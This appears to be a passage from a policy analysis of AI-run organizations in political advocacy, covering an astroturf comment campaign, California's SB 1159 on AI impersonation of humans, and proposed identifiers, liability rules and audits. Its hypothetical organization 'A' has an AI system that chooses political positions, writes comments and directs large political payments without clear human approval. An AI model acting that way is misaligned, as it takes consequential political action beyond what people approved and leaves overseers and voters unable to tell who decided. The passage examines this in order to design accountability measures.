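Reporters traced the campaign to Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant who had taken credit for it in a sponsored article, but he did not answer questions about who paid for it. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent of a gas utility that opposed the rules. This connection is a lead, but it does not show that Sempra paid. Identifying the funder would probably take a subpoena, as it did with the fake net neutrality comments.

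The case helped persuade California to pass SB 1159, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) provides that AI systems are not "persons" under several state laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a human being contacted an agency. People may still use AI to help them comment, as long as they do not send far more than a person ordinarily would.

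The bill had wide support from cities and counties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed it, arguing that it created barriers to public participation without doing much about fraud. The committee's proposed ban on impersonating people addresses part of that objection.

SB 1159 would reveal little about A. Corporations still count as persons, so A could file a comment in its own name even if its AI system had chosen the position and written every word. The legislature said it meant to include organizations "capable of genuine participation in democratic governance", but did not say whether an AI-run company qualifies. An early version of the bill also covered the Political Reform Act, California's law on campaign money and lobbying, according to the California Senate Judiciary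 Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). The signed text does not list that act.

### Identifiers, liability and audits

Three measures could make AI-run organizations easier to hold to account. What each would achieve is again inference.

An agent identifier would be a label on an AI system's messages or payments that points to the organization responsible for it. A Senate office could use one to connect 2,000 emails to A, and could decline to read messages without a label. The identifier would help outsiders much less in tracing the money, because B already knows that A paid $1 million and can keep that private.

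Liability rules could make an organization responsible for whatever its AI system spends, whether or not a person approved it. Its directors would then have a reason to set limits and review political payments. But they might also keep fewer records if those records could be used against them. A liability rule would therefore work better with a duty to preserve approvals and logs.

Audit access comes closest to showing who decided. An independent auditor could compare A's approvals with its bank statements, which A cannot easily alter, and publish only whether a person had approved each large political payment. Voters would learn whether people were making the decisions, and A would not have to publish its strategy. The auditor would still depend on A's logs to tell a considered approval from a careless one. A court might also object under *Bonta* to a rule that singled out political payments.
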